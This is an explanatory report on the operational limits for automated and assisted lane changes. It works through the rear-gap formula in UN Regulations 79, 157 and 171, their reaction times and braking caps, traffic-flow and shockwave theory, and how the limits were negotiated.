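# Operational limits for lane changes by automated vehicles: safety margins, throughput and shockwaves

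## What happens in a lane change and how traffic flow is measured

A lane change on a motorway takes several seconds and puts the vehicle directly in front of another one, whose driver may have to brake. Human drivers judge by eye whether there is room, but an automated vehicle needs numerical limits on how fast it may move sideways, how close the vehicle behind may be, and how much braking the lane change may force on others. Regulators set some of these operational limits, and manufacturers set the rest in software.

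A car travelling at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a busy motorway is coming up on a slower lorry. In the lane to its left, another car approaches from behind at 130 km/h, closing the gap by 8.3 m every second. The slower car pulls out when there are 25 m between the bumpers. If the driver behind needs one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by 8.3 m before the braking starts and by another 11.6 m before the speeds match. That leaves 5 m between two cars at 100 km/h. Braking at 3 m/s² is also severe by motorway standards. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) classes anything above that as a hard reaction, uncommon on highways. The driver behind the braking car has to slow down too.

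Now suppose a rule requires a gap of 75 m behind the car. After the same one-second reaction, the vehicle behind only needs to brake at 1 m/s², and 32 m remain when the speeds match. But if the left lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, one passes every two seconds on average, which at 130 km/h is every 72 m, including the vehicle's length. The average space between two vehicles is therefore too short for the rear gap alone, and the car also needs room for itself and for the distance to the vehicle ahead. It has to wait for an unusually large opening. While it waits, it reaches the lorry and slows to, say, 85 km/h. This raises the speed difference from 30 to 45 km/h, so a gentle lane change would need even more room.

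### Five vehicles and five stages

A vehicle changing lane interacts with up to four others. The old leader drives ahead of it in the original lane and is often the slow vehicle that prompted the manoeuvre. The old follower drives behind it in that lane and gains space when it leaves. The new leader drives ahead of it in the target lane. The new follower ends up directly behind it in the target lane, and the rear gap is the bumper-to-bumper distance between the two. Most of the argument over limits concerns the new follower, whose driver has to respond to a manoeuvre they did not choose.

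A lane change starts when the driver or the software chooses a lane and checks the gaps there. The indicator comes on, and the vehicle begins to move sideways, its lateral speed rising from zero to a peak. While it crosses the line, the vehicle occupies both lanes, so the follower in each lane has to allow for it. Its lateral speed then falls back to zero in the middle of the new lane.

In live-traffic tests near Nashville, Mattas and colleagues found that one car's system needed about five seconds to complete a lane change and the others seven or more. In *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues simulated the process as two seconds, one in both lanes and one inside the new lane. The simulation may therefore understate how long a real lane change blocks road space.

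The size of the rear gap also depends on when it is measured. The UN rule that the Nashville team used for comparison uses the distance when the system starts the manoeuvre. For human drivers on German motorways, the simulation study used the distance when the vehicle crossed the lane marking. With a closing speed of 30 km/h and no braking, two readings three seconds apart differ by 25 m. The new follower does not always wait for the crossing before slowing down. In one recorded German case, the driver began to slow before the other car had finished moving over.

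### Why the vehicle changes lane, and who is driving

A driver makes a discretionary lane change for speed or comfort and can put it off. A mandatory lane change is necessary to follow the route or to leave a lane that ends. *Traffic Flow Theory* (Knoop, 2018), a textbook from Delft University of Technology, adds the courtesy lane change, which a driver makes only to help somebody else, for instance by clearing the lane next to a slip road. A strict limit on lane changes has more serious consequences when the change is mandatory. A car that cannot overtake a lorry loses some time, but one that cannot change lanes for its exit misses it, and one that cannot leave an ending lane may have to stop there.

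Assisted and automated lane changes differ in who is responsible for them. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. Under its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), levels 1 and 2 are "Driver Support Systems", while systems at levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task while active. An assisted lane change is therefore one that the car steers at level 2 while a human driver supervises and stays responsible, and an automated lane change is one made by a system at level 3 or higher.

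Lane-change systems differ in how much the driver must do to start a lane change. All five cars that changed lanes by themselves in the Nashville tests did so when the driver asked. One could also suggest a lane change and carry it out once the driver confirmed. Another could start one without a request or confirmation, which regulators call a system-initiated lane change. That car was still level 2, and the driver remained responsible.

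Many countries, including Japan and the European Union's members, apply UN vehicle regulations that treat level 2 and level 3 systems separately. Regulation 79 covers level 2, joined on 22 September 2024 by *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems on motorways. Its first version prohibited lane changes and capped the speed at 60 km/h. An amendment permitted lane changes and raised the cap to 130 km/h, effective 4 January 2023 according to *UN R157* (2021), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' online tracker of vehicle rules. All three regulations contain a critical distance, the smallest rear gap at which the system may change lane, given both vehicles' speeds. The United States has no equivalent, which is why the Nashville team tested there.

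Researchers can buy level 2 cars and measure how they behave in traffic. Mattas and colleagues used simulation to study level 3 systems because these were not yet widely available. They simulated only discretionary lane changes, reasoning that the systems work only on motorways and leave mandatory lane changes to the human driver.

### Gaps in metres and in seconds

A distance in metres means little without a speed, so gaps are also measured in time. The time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. A follower 40 m behind has a time gap of 1.1 seconds at 130 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 100 km/h. Knoop calls the time gap the net time headway, to distinguish it from the gross headway, which includes the time needed to cover a vehicle's length.

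Time to collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. It is the time until impact if neither changes speed or direction. In the opening example, the cars are 40 m apart and their speeds differ by 30 km/h, so the time to collision is 4.8 seconds. If both drove at 100 km/h, the distance would never close and the time to collision would be undefined. Time gap and time to collision indicate different dangers. A car tailgating at matched speed has a dangerously short time gap but no defined time to collision, while a fast car 100 m away may have to brake even though its time gap is comfortable.

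### Flow, density and speed

Time gaps describe pairs of vehicles. For traffic as a whole, engineers use three averages. Flow, or throughput, is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour. Density is the number of vehicles on a kilometre of road at one moment. Speed is the average over the vehicles on that stretch. They obey one equation:

flow = density × speed, or q = k × u

Knoop derives the relation between flow, density and speed from single vehicles. The spacing between two vehicles, measured front to front, equals the headway in seconds times the speed. Flow is one divided by the average headway, and density is one divided by the average spacing. A headway of four seconds therefore gives 900 vehicles an hour, and a spacing of 100 m gives 10 vehicles per kilometre. Dividing the flow by the density gives a speed of 90 km/h, which is the same as 100 m in four seconds.

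A detector in the road surface records a larger share of fast vehicles than is present on the road at any moment, so a plain average of its readings overstates the speed of traffic. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour pass at 120 km/h and another 600 at 40 km/h. The plain average is 80 km/h, which would put the density at 15 vehicles per kilometre. But the fast group contributes 5 vehicles to each kilometre and the slow group 15, so the true density is 20 and the true average speed is 60 km/h. Knoop shows that on the A9 near Amsterdam the plain average could be twice the correct one. The error is worst at low speeds, when congestion studies most need an accurate average.

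Flow is zero both on an empty road and on a road full of stationary cars. In between, it rises with density up to a maximum, the capacity, and then falls as vehicles slow each other down. According to Knoop, the shortest average headway that motorway drivers sustain is about 1.5 to 2 seconds, which gives a capacity of 1,800 to 2,400 vehicles an hour per lane, typically at 20 to 28 vehicles per kilometre. Below capacity, the same flow can occur at two different combinations of density and speed. For example, a lane carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour may hold 15 vehicles per kilometre at 100 km/h, or 50 at 30 km/h.

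### Shockwaves

When traffic in one condition runs into traffic in another, the boundary between them usually moves. That moving boundary is a shockwave. The idea goes back to Lighthill and Whitham (1955), in *A theory of traffic flow on long crowded roads*, who described how vehicles reduce speed rather suddenly when they enter a denser stretch. The speed of the boundary is

w = (q2 − q1) / (k2 − k1)

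where 1 stands for the traffic upstream, 2 for the traffic downstream, and a negative w means that the boundary travels against the direction of driving.

Suppose free traffic in a single lane, at 1,800 vehicles an hour and 18 per kilometre (100 km/h), meets slow traffic at 1,500 an hour and 50 per kilometre (30 km/h). The formula gives a shockwave speed of −300 / 32, or about −9 km/h. Counting vehicles gives the same result. If the downstream end of the slow stretch stays put, 1,800 vehicles arrive each hour and 1,500 leave, so 300 accumulate. A kilometre of slow traffic holds 32 more vehicles than a kilometre of free traffic, so the slow stretch has to grow at its upstream end by a little over 9 km in an hour to hold the extra 300. A driver 1.5 km behind the disturbance when it starts would meet it within a minute.

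The general derivation counts vehicles in the same way. Vehicles reach the moving boundary at a rate of k1 × (u1 − w) and leave it at a rate of k2 × (u2 − w). No vehicle disappears in between, so the two rates are equal, and solving for w gives the formula.

A shockwave can also travel with the traffic. Knoop gives the example of a three-lane road that narrows to two lanes, which together can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour. While 5,000 vehicles an hour arrive, the tail of the queue moves upstream at 7.3 km/h. When arrivals fall to 2,500 an hour, the tail moves downstream at 8.9 km/h until the queue is gone.

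The formula takes both traffic conditions as given and treats the change of speed as instantaneous. It predicts where a slowdown will go once it exists, but not whether one lane change can produce a lasting slowdown.

A stop-and-go wave is a band of slow or stopped traffic that travels upstream through a queue. Both of its edges are shockwaves, with vehicles braking at the upstream edge and accelerating at the downstream one. Knoop describes waves in which vehicles nearly stop for a few minutes, even though there is no obstacle at the front. Both edges move upstream at roughly 15 to 20 km/h, so the band keeps its length and can travel a long way. Whether light braking grows into such a band depends largely on string stability. A line of vehicles is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

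### What an operational limit can act on

Mattas and colleagues end their account of the Nashville tests with a call for research into the operational limits that would best serve safety and efficiency. Such limits can act on five things:

- The gap. A rule can require a minimum distance or time gap to the new follower, and another to the new leader.
- The imposed braking, meaning the deceleration that the lane change forces on the new follower. Gap and braking are linked, since for given speeds and a given reaction time a shorter gap means harder braking, but a rule can cap the braking directly and leave the system to work out the gap.
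- The sideways movement. A cap on lateral speed or acceleration makes for a smoother ride, and it also lengthens the time that the car spends across two lanes.
- The signalling. A minimum indicator time before the car moves over gives the driver behind a warning, and a regulator may then assume a quicker reaction.
- The place or the reason. Regulation 157 confines its systems to motorways. A manufacturer can be stricter still: a sixth car at Nashville made no assisted lane changes on the test section, because its maker had restricted the function to certain roads and this was not one of them. A rule could likewise allow mandatory lane changes where it forbids discretionary ones.

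## The minimum distance to the vehicle behind in UN rules

The UN regulations cap the braking that a lane change may impose on the new follower, and the minimum rear gap follows from that cap. Regulation 157, for level 3 systems on motorways, sets it at 3 m/s². The gap must also never shrink below the distance that the vehicle changing lane covers in one second. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) expresses both conditions in words. Regulation 79, the older rule for assisted lane changes, contains them as a formula for the critical distance:

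s = (v_rear − v_ego) × t_reaction + (v_rear − v_ego)² / (2a) + v_ego × t_gap

Here v_rear is the speed of the new follower and v_ego is the speed of the vehicle changing lane, both in metres per second. The follower starts to brake after t_reaction seconds and decelerates at a rate a. The time gap left after braking is t_gap.

### From a braking limit to a distance

The formula adds three distances. It treats the speed of the vehicle changing lane as constant, so only the follower's speed changes. In the earlier example, a car travels at 100 km/h and another approaches from behind at 130 km/h. The reaction time is 0.4 s.

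- Before the follower brakes, it closes at the full speed difference of 8.33 m/s. In 0.4 s the gap shrinks by 3.3 m.
- Braking at 3 m/s² then removes the speed difference in 2.8 s. The difference falls evenly to zero, so its average is half the starting value, and the gap shrinks by another 11.6 m. In symbols, the braking lasts (v_rear − v_ego)/a seconds at an average closing speed of (v_rear − v_ego)/2, and multiplying the two gives the second term.
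- When the speeds match, the gap is at its smallest. It must still equal one second of travel, which at 100 km/h is 27.8 m.

The total is 43 m. With a reaction time of 1.4 s, which the rules also use, it is 51 m. The 25 m gap described at the start of the previous section is too short in both cases.

Almost two thirds of the 43 m is the final one-second gap, which leaves a large margin against a collision. A driver who did not react for 3.7 s after the other car crossed the line could still just avoid hitting it by braking at 3 m/s². The margin against unpleasant braking is much smaller. At exactly 43 m, the follower has to brake at the full 3 m/s² to keep the one-second gap, and Mattas and colleagues class anything harder as uncommon on highways.

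| Vehicle changing lane | New follower | Critical distance, 0.4 s reaction | Critical distance, 1.4 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 110 km/h | 30 m | 33 m |
| 100 km/h | 130 km/h | 43 m | 51 m |
| 85 km/h | 130 km/h | 55 m | 67 m |
| 100 km/h | 160 km/h | 81 m | 97 m |

The second term contains the square of the speed difference, so that term dominates when the vehicle behind is much faster. The car that slowed to 85 km/h behind a lorry needs 55 m instead of 43 m, even though it travels less far in one second.

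Vehicles rarely hold a constant speed while changing lane. If the car slows at 1 m/s² as it moves over, the follower's braking at 3 m/s² reduces the speed difference by only 2 m/s every second, and the second term grows from 11.6 m to more than 17 m. If the car accelerates at 1 m/s², the term shrinks to less than 9 m. Regulation 157 requires the system to consider both deceleration and acceleration. A system that speeds up before or during the lane change can therefore use gaps that would be too short for one that holds its speed.

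### The same numbers in three regulations

Regulation 171, for level 2 driver control assistance systems, has the same limit of 3 m/s² and the same one-second gap. UNECE wrote it for systems that go beyond what Regulation 79 allows. The older rule remains in use, and a system approved under it needs a second approval only if its manufacturer declares it part of a driver control assistance system. *Assisted Driving Functions (L2) on rural roads* (2026), from the German insurers' association GDV, describes Regulation 79 as the basis of approval for the level 2 functions then on the market.

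The limit differs in legal force between the two newer regulations. Under Regulation 157, a system making an ordinary lane change "shall not" force the vehicle behind to brake harder than the limit, while under Regulation 171 the system "shall be designed to" avoid doing so. The introduction to Regulation 171 reserves that wording for requirements that are hard to verify by testing performance and easier to check in the design, for example by analysing the control strategy. A single lane change that forces the vehicle behind to brake at 3.5 m/s² is therefore weaker evidence of a breach under Regulation 171 than under Regulation 157.

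Regulation 157 also gives way to national law. Its braking limit applies only where a country has no more specific traffic rule.

### Two reaction times

Both newer regulations set two reaction times, depending on whether the two vehicles were visible to each other. The shorter, 0.4 s, applies if the system detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least one second while the automated vehicle was moving sideways but had not yet crossed the line. Otherwise the system must assume 1.4 s.

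The two values differ by that one second, and they fit a driver who needs 1.4 s to react from the first visible sideways movement. A new follower who had a clear view for one second before the crossing needs only another 0.4 s, while one whose view a van blocked until the car reached the line still needs the full 1.4 s. The regulations use the system's view as a proxy for the other driver's, because if the sensors can detect the full width of the approaching car, its driver can probably see the car that is moving over. That driver might be looking elsewhere, and the rule allows for this only through the reserve in the final one-second gap.

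The extra second lengthens the minimum distance by how much the vehicle behind closes in that time, which is 8 m at a speed difference of 30 km/h and 14 m at 50 km/h. In dense traffic, other vehicles often block the view, so a system may have to use the longer distance when long gaps are rare.

### When the system has to measure the gap

Regulations 157 and 171 divide a lane change into a procedure and a manoeuvre. The procedure begins when the indicator comes on. The manoeuvre begins later, when the front tyre crosses the outer edge of the lane marking, and ends when the rear wheels have fully crossed it. The reaction time runs from the start of the manoeuvre, so the critical distance applies when the front tyre crosses the marking. Regulation 79 also applies its test at the start of the manoeuvre.

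Regulation 171 normally requires three seconds of indicating before the crossing. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the gap shrinks by 25 m in that time. To have 43 m at the line, the car needs 68 m when it starts to signal, unless the driver behind slows down. The system therefore has to measure gaps longer than the minimum and predict how they will change. Regulation 157 allows the system to start the procedure when enough space is "already available or expected to become available shortly".

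If the driver behind slows on seeing the indicator, the gap grows and the lane change may become lawful. The calculation at the line does not include this earlier slowing. A system could therefore stay within the 3 m/s² limit on every lane change and still cause many small slowdowns before it crosses.

### Followers that are no faster

The formula applies to a follower that is catching up. When the follower is travelling at the same speed or slower, Regulation 157 requires the gap at the start of the manoeuvre to be at least the distance that the follower travels in one second. At 100 km/h this is 28 m, the same as the formula gives when the speed difference is zero. At 90 km/h it is 25 m. Regulation 171 has no separate number for this case. Its general requirement is that the lane change must not force a vehicle in the target lane to "unmanageably decelerate".

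A one-second gap to the vehicle behind can still be hard to find. In a lane that carries 1,800 vehicles an hour at 100 km/h, the average opening between cars 4.5 m long is 51 m. A car changing lanes needs 60 m, including its own length, to have one second behind it and one second ahead, so the average opening is too short even with no speed difference.

On a road with three or more lanes, a vehicle can also enter the target lane from the lane beyond it. Regulation 157 requires the system to judge whether another vehicle is about to do so, partly from its indicator. If the sensors cannot read the indicator, the system must treat an approaching vehicle in the lane beyond as if it were already in the target lane, so the critical distance applies to that vehicle too.

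### When the sensors see nobody

A vehicle may be beyond sensor range, so when the system detects none in the lane, Regulation 157 requires it to assume that a fast vehicle is at exactly the limit of its rearward detection range. The assumed speed is the legal maximum plus 30 km/h or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The system then calculates the minimum distance as usual, with the 0.4 s reaction time.

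On a road with a 130 km/h limit, the rules assume that a vehicle is approaching from behind at 160 km/h. A car travelling at 100 km/h then needs a rearward sensor range of at least 81 m to change lane. With a 120 km/h limit, the assumed speed is 150 km/h and the required range falls to 65 m. Sensor range is therefore in effect an operational limit, even when the road behind is empty.

Regulation 171 is less demanding. It assumes a vehicle behind travelling at the legal maximum speed or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. If the system proposes the lane change and the driver confirms it, the assumed speed rises to 10% above the legal maximum, still capped at 130 km/h. Where the target lane has just begun, the system must confirm that there is no vehicle along the existing length of that lane.

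A BMW technical document on the 2018 X5, a level 2 car, gives a range of about 70 m for the sensors that detect traffic behind. On an apparently empty motorway with a 130 km/h limit, the formula implies that a car with that range could change lane only at about 109 km/h or more under Regulation 157, and about 72 km/h or more under Regulation 171. A slower car needs to detect traffic further back because the vehicle assumed to be behind approaches it faster. Longer-range rear sensors would therefore permit more lane changes without reducing the gap left for following vehicles.

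The assumed approach speed is capped, however, and some traffic exceeds the cap. On a motorway without a speed limit, a car may approach at 200 km/h. The critical distance for a vehicle at 100 km/h is then 168 m, twice the range that satisfies the rule. If the fast car is just beyond an 81 m range when the slower vehicle crosses the line, its driver must brake at about 5.5 m/s² just to avoid contact.

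### Looser limits when the driver does not take over

If the driver does not respond to a level 3 system's request to take back control, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a standstill. The manoeuvre begins at the earliest ten seconds after the request, or immediately after a severe failure. Stopping on the hard shoulder usually endangers fewer people than stopping in a running lane, but getting there may require one or more lane changes. Regulation 157 permits speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can make these lane changes.

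For these lane changes the United Nations text relaxes all three values in the formula:

- The braking limit rises from 3.0 to 3.7 m/s².
- The reaction time can fall to zero. This requires at least three seconds of indicating and one second of sideways movement before the crossing, with the full width of the approaching vehicle in view.
- The final gap can fall to 0.5 s if the car moves towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. In other cases it stays at one second.

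With all three at their loosest, the car at 100 km/h needs only 23 m to a follower at 130 km/h, made up of 9.4 m for the braking and 13.9 m for the final gap. If it has to move into a faster lane, it needs 37 m. This half-second final gap is short by the standards of ordinary traffic law. In Austria, following at 0.2 to 0.4 s brings a fine and a recorded offence, according to *Safety distance* on the government portal oesterreich.gv.at.

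In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the minimum gap to a follower that is no faster than the car changing lanes is 0.7 s. At 100 km/h, a follower at the same speed must therefore be at least 19 m behind. Oddly, a follower closing at 10 km/h may be only 15 m behind if the car is moving towards a slower lane. The distance required for a closing follower is longer than for one at the same speed only when the speed difference exceeds about 23 km/h.

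The duty is also weaker in a minimal risk manoeuvre, where the system "shall aim" not to exceed the braking limit, than in an ordinary lane change, where it "shall not" exceed it. Apart from this emergency case, the limits do not depend on how necessary a lane change is. The same 3 m/s² and one second apply to a car that must leave an ending lane and to a car that is changing lanes to pass a lorry.

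### The duty to avoid making others brake

For ordinary lane changes, Regulation 157 requires the system to "aim not to make an approaching vehicle in the target lane decelerate", particularly when the lane change is not urgent, such as when overtaking. The system may make that vehicle brake, up to the 3 m/s² limit, only where the traffic situation makes it necessary.

Taken literally, this duty requires far more than the critical distance. If the car changing lane stays at 100 km/h, a follower at 130 km/h must eventually slow down, however long the gap. To avoid that, the car has to let the faster vehicle pass first or accelerate to its speed. Accelerating from 100 to 130 km/h at 1 m/s² takes 8.3 s, during which the follower gains 35 m. A one-second gap at the new speed adds 36 m, so the starting gap must be 71 m, compared with 43 m under the braking limit.

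The word "aim" allows exceptions. The introduction to Regulation 171 explains that it marks requirements that a system should generally meet but that may be inappropriate or unachievable in some circumstances. Regulation 171 imposes a similar duty, but only for lane changes that the system proposes and the driver confirms. When a driver requests a lane change directly, as with the cars tested near Nashville, the system has to respect only the braking limit.

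If systems followed the duty closely, it would help traffic flow as well as safety, because it would prevent slowdowns that could travel upstream. But it protects traffic flow only weakly. It sets no limit that an authority could test, such as a maximum share of lane changes that cause braking. It covers only the approaching vehicle, not the line of traffic behind it. The remaining one-second gap is also shorter than what many drivers keep. Knoop puts the average headway at capacity at 1.5 to 2 s, so a driver who wants the usual distance back has to keep slowing after the rule is satisfied.

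Under a strict reading, the system must refuse any opening where the vehicle behind would have to slow even a little. In dense traffic that rules out nearly every opening, so the system may stay behind a lorry for a long time. The critical distance does not define how long a wait is acceptable.

Regulation 157 mentions traffic flow in its rule for when another vehicle cuts in ahead of the automated one. The system must then restore its following distance without harsh braking and with strategies against significant string instability, "in order to not disrupt traffic flow". The target-lane rules contain no matching requirement to limit the disturbance that the automated vehicle's own lane change sends through several vehicles behind it.

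### How the limits came about

The paragraphs on the target lane give no reasons for their values and cite no measurements of drivers. The main limits, 3 m/s², 0.4 s and one second, were already in Regulation 79 before Regulation 157 was written. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had a major part in adapting Regulation 79 to assisted lane changes. The car industry pointed out in a 2018 paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2018), that the regulation's steering provisions are written for a constantly engaged driver. At level 3 nobody supervises the lane change, so it was not obvious that the same limits would be adequate.

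GRVA, the UNECE working party on automated vehicles, and a special interest group under it drafted the rules. In February 2020, the manufacturers' organisation OICA and the United Kingdom wanted the first version of Regulation 157 to allow lane changes in emergencies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA could not agree to this without provisions to govern such lane changes.

Germany proposed a general lane-change function that September. Session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs show broad support from European countries, China and South Korea, while Japan, Canada and the United States did not back it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another draft from the same session proposed changes to Germany's text on when a lane change counts as critical and on the rear detection range. Those two provisions later determined the length of the rear gap.

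In February 2021, the American expert wanted to separate emergency lane changes from "convenience lane changes" and leave the latter to a different group. The French expert complained that month that the interest group had not discussed speeds, accelerations, decelerations and tyre performance. A vehicle's grip changes over its life because tyres wear and drivers replace them, sometimes with winter tyres. The final formula uses one braking value, 3 m/s², for all conditions, so the critical distance is the same on a wet road, where a follower may be able to brake that hard but with less in reserve.

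Most of the detailed argument followed that year. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists the contributions:

- Germany explained its views on the distance to the rear in June.
- The European Commission and its Joint Research Centre put forward an alternative way to assess safety, the Fuzzy Safety Model, also in June.
- In July, OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA explained the parameters they proposed for lane changes and set out which decelerations they considered feasible.
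- Japan submitted a method for validating lane-change scenarios in July and a definition of the criterion for regular lane changes in December.

Disagreement continued until the end of the negotiations. According to the list kept by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan, the United Kingdom and the two industry associations all brought further papers to a meeting on 17 and 18 January 2022, and the group's leadership responded with a compromise proposal. GRVA adopted the final text in May and sent it to the vote in June. This history suggests that the values were negotiated, and there is no sign in it that anyone chose them by calculating their effect on throughput.

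### Changes since 2023

Germany returned to the problem of very fast traffic in November 2024, when it proposed restricting ordinary lane changes under Regulation 157, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The system may make them only on roads where it can judge how fast another vehicle is approaching and cope with that speed. Large buses and heavy lorries may make them only where the target lane has a speed limit for all vehicles. UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the change in 2025 by 37 votes to none, GlobalAutoRegs reports. For cars, this closes part of the gap left by the 160 km/h assumption, but it does so by requiring the system to cope with the approaching vehicle's speed instead of setting a longer minimum range.

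GRVA approved further supplements to Regulation 157 in September 2026, for a vote in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they cover safety management and the approval procedure and do not change the minimum distance to the vehicle behind.

Regulation 171 is changing faster. Its original text had a heading for system-initiated lane changes with only the word "Reserved" beneath it. In January 2026, GRVA approved a draft second revision, the 02 series of amendments, which extends the scope for system-initiated manoeuvres and hands-off driving, and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) also record that China and Norway asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. Norway added that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The task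 force's chair replied that each revision added new uses rather than fixing safety defects, and GRVA's chair invited delegations to supply safety data.

A smaller change matters more for the rear gap. In May 2026, GRVA approved supplements to the earlier versions of Regulation 171, for a vote in November. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), they would let a system depart from the rear-gap calculation at speeds up to 60 km/h if the manufacturer explains its approach to the approval authority. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the original proposal refers to "alternative strategies" for lane changes at lower speeds.

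Manufacturers might want this exception for slow queues. With 50 vehicles per kilometre at 30 km/h, the average gap between cars is 15.5 m. A car moving into that gap needs 8.3 m to stay one second ahead of the vehicle behind, and is itself 4.5 m long, which leaves 2.7 m, or 0.3 s, to the vehicle ahead. A system that respects the one-second rule will seldom get into such a queue unless another driver makes room. The exception would replace a fixed number with the authority's judgement in the traffic where stop-and-go waves occur, and it sets no new minimum.

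### Automated driving rules without a critical distance

In June 2026 the World Forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. They require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after sale. The systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules come in two legal forms because the countries involved belong to different treaties. One is a UN regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs numbers 185, and the other is a global technical regulation that also addresses countries such as the United States.

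Neither form follows the approach of Regulation 157. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft global technical regulation by the law firm Sidley, finds general duties, such as not causing a collision, but no quantitative performance requirements. UN News describes similarly general duties. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument may include a minimum rear gap, but the manufacturer chooses and defends its value.

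This gives designers freedom that the older rules do not. A system could accept a shorter gap in a slow queue, or require a longer one when traffic behind is dense enough for a slowdown to spread. This freedom also makes systems harder to compare, since two manufacturers may defend different distances for the same pair of speeds. And a safety case about collisions need not cover delay to other traffic. The follow-up working group meets from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the performance of the driving task and the assessment of competent and careful driving, and numerical limits could return under those topics.

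American federal law sets no minimum rear gap for automated lane changes. According to Sidley, manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, no federal regulation for automated driving systems existed when the global rules were being drafted, and those rules do not by themselves change American law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would widen the powers of the federal road safety agency and replace the current state-by-state rules. The law requires existing federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which suits a formula better than a safety case.

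China took part in drafting the global rules and supports them. For driver assistance, however, its representative told GRVA in January 2026 that China was developing its own national standard while following Regulation 171 closely. In May, according to GlobalAutoRegs, China objected that a proposed category of "highway-like" roads did not fit its road classification. A car sold in Europe, China and the United States may therefore need different lane-change settings in each market, even where the traffic and speeds are the same.

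## Limits on steering, signalling and braking during the manoeuvre

The critical distance determines whether a system may cross the line. Other limits cover how sharply it may steer, how long it must signal first and how hard it may brake during the manoeuvre. UN Regulation 157 requires level 3 systems to aim for no more than 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration, the rate at which the car's sideways speed changes. UN Regulation 171 allows level 2 systems up to 1.5 m/s². The paragraphs that set these values give no reason for the difference.

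Both figures exclude the lateral acceleration the car needs to follow a bend. Regulation 171 also caps the total at 3.5 m/s². This cap matters only on bends that require more than 2 m/s² by themselves, which at 100 km/h means a radius of less than about 390 m.

Regulation 171 also limits lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Average jerk over any half second may not exceed 5 m/s³, so lateral acceleration can change by at most 2.5 m/s² in that time. A car may therefore go from zero to the full 1.5 m/s² at once, but may not switch at once from 1.5 m/s² in one direction to 1.5 m/s² in the other, a change of 3 m/s².

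### How an acceleration limit sets a minimum duration

To change lane, a car has to move about 3.5 m sideways, from the middle of one lane to the middle of the next. In the first half of the movement it accelerates towards the new lane, and in the second half it accelerates the other way to stop moving sideways. Suppose the acceleration follows a sine wave with a peak of a over a total duration T. After t seconds it is

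a × sin(2πt / T)

Integrating this gives the lateral speed, (aT / 2π) × (1 − cos(2πt / T)), which is zero at the start and the end and peaks halfway. Integrating again over the whole duration gives the distance moved, D = aT² / 2π. Solving for the duration gives

T = √(2πD / a)

A 3.5 m shift takes at least 4.7 s if lateral acceleration is limited to 1 m/s², and 3.8 s if it is limited to 1.5 m/s². The minimum duration is inversely proportional to the square root of the acceleration, so halving it requires four times the acceleration.

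A sine-shaped movement is smooth, but it is not the quickest for a given acceleration limit. If the jerk limit is ignored, a car that accelerated at the full limit one way and then abruptly the other way would need 3.7 s at 1 m/s² and 3.1 s at 1.5 m/s². The sine-shaped movement stays within the jerk limit, since its jerk peaks at 2.5 m/s³ even at the higher acceleration.

Most of the cars that changed lane automatically near Nashville took seven seconds or more. If they followed this pattern, their lateral acceleration peaked at no more than about 0.5 m/s², half the limit in Regulation 157. Their manufacturers chose a slower movement than either regulation would have required.

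### Warning time and time across the line

A slower lane change gives other drivers more time to notice and react, but the car occupies two lanes for longer. The sine formula gives a rough estimate of the size of these effects. The table assumes a 1.9 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, so the car has to move 0.8 m before its front tyre reaches the line.

| Peak lateral acceleration | Total duration | Sideways movement before the tyre reaches the line | Time across the line |
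|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m/s² | 7.0 s | 2.5 s | 2.0 s |
| 1.0 m/s² | 4.7 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 3.8 s | 1.4 s | 1.1 s |

The difference between the two regulations is small. Raising lateral acceleration from 1 to 1.5 m/s² gives the new follower 0.3 s less warning, in which a car closing at 30 km/h gains 2.5 m, but the car changing lanes clears the line about a quarter of a second faster. The difference is larger for a seven-second lane change, which keeps the car across the line almost twice as long as one at 1.5 m/s².

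The driver behind gets a shorter useful warning than the table suggests, because the car starts moving sideways gently and the driver is unlikely to notice the first part of the movement. At 1 m/s², the car has moved 3 cm after half a second and 20 cm after a full second.

A system may assume the shorter reaction time of 0.4 s only after the car has moved sideways for one second. At a lateral acceleration limit of either 1 or 1.5 m/s², the car takes longer than that to reach the line, so the choice between them does not affect the critical distance. The car would cross the line in less than one second only if its lateral acceleration reached about 2.8 m/s².

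Regulation 157 contains a comparable figure for cases where the automated vehicle is the new follower. The automated vehicle must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if, among other conditions, the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before the slower vehicle was 30 cm over the line. A sine-shaped lane change at either limit takes more than twice that long to reach 30 cm over the line.

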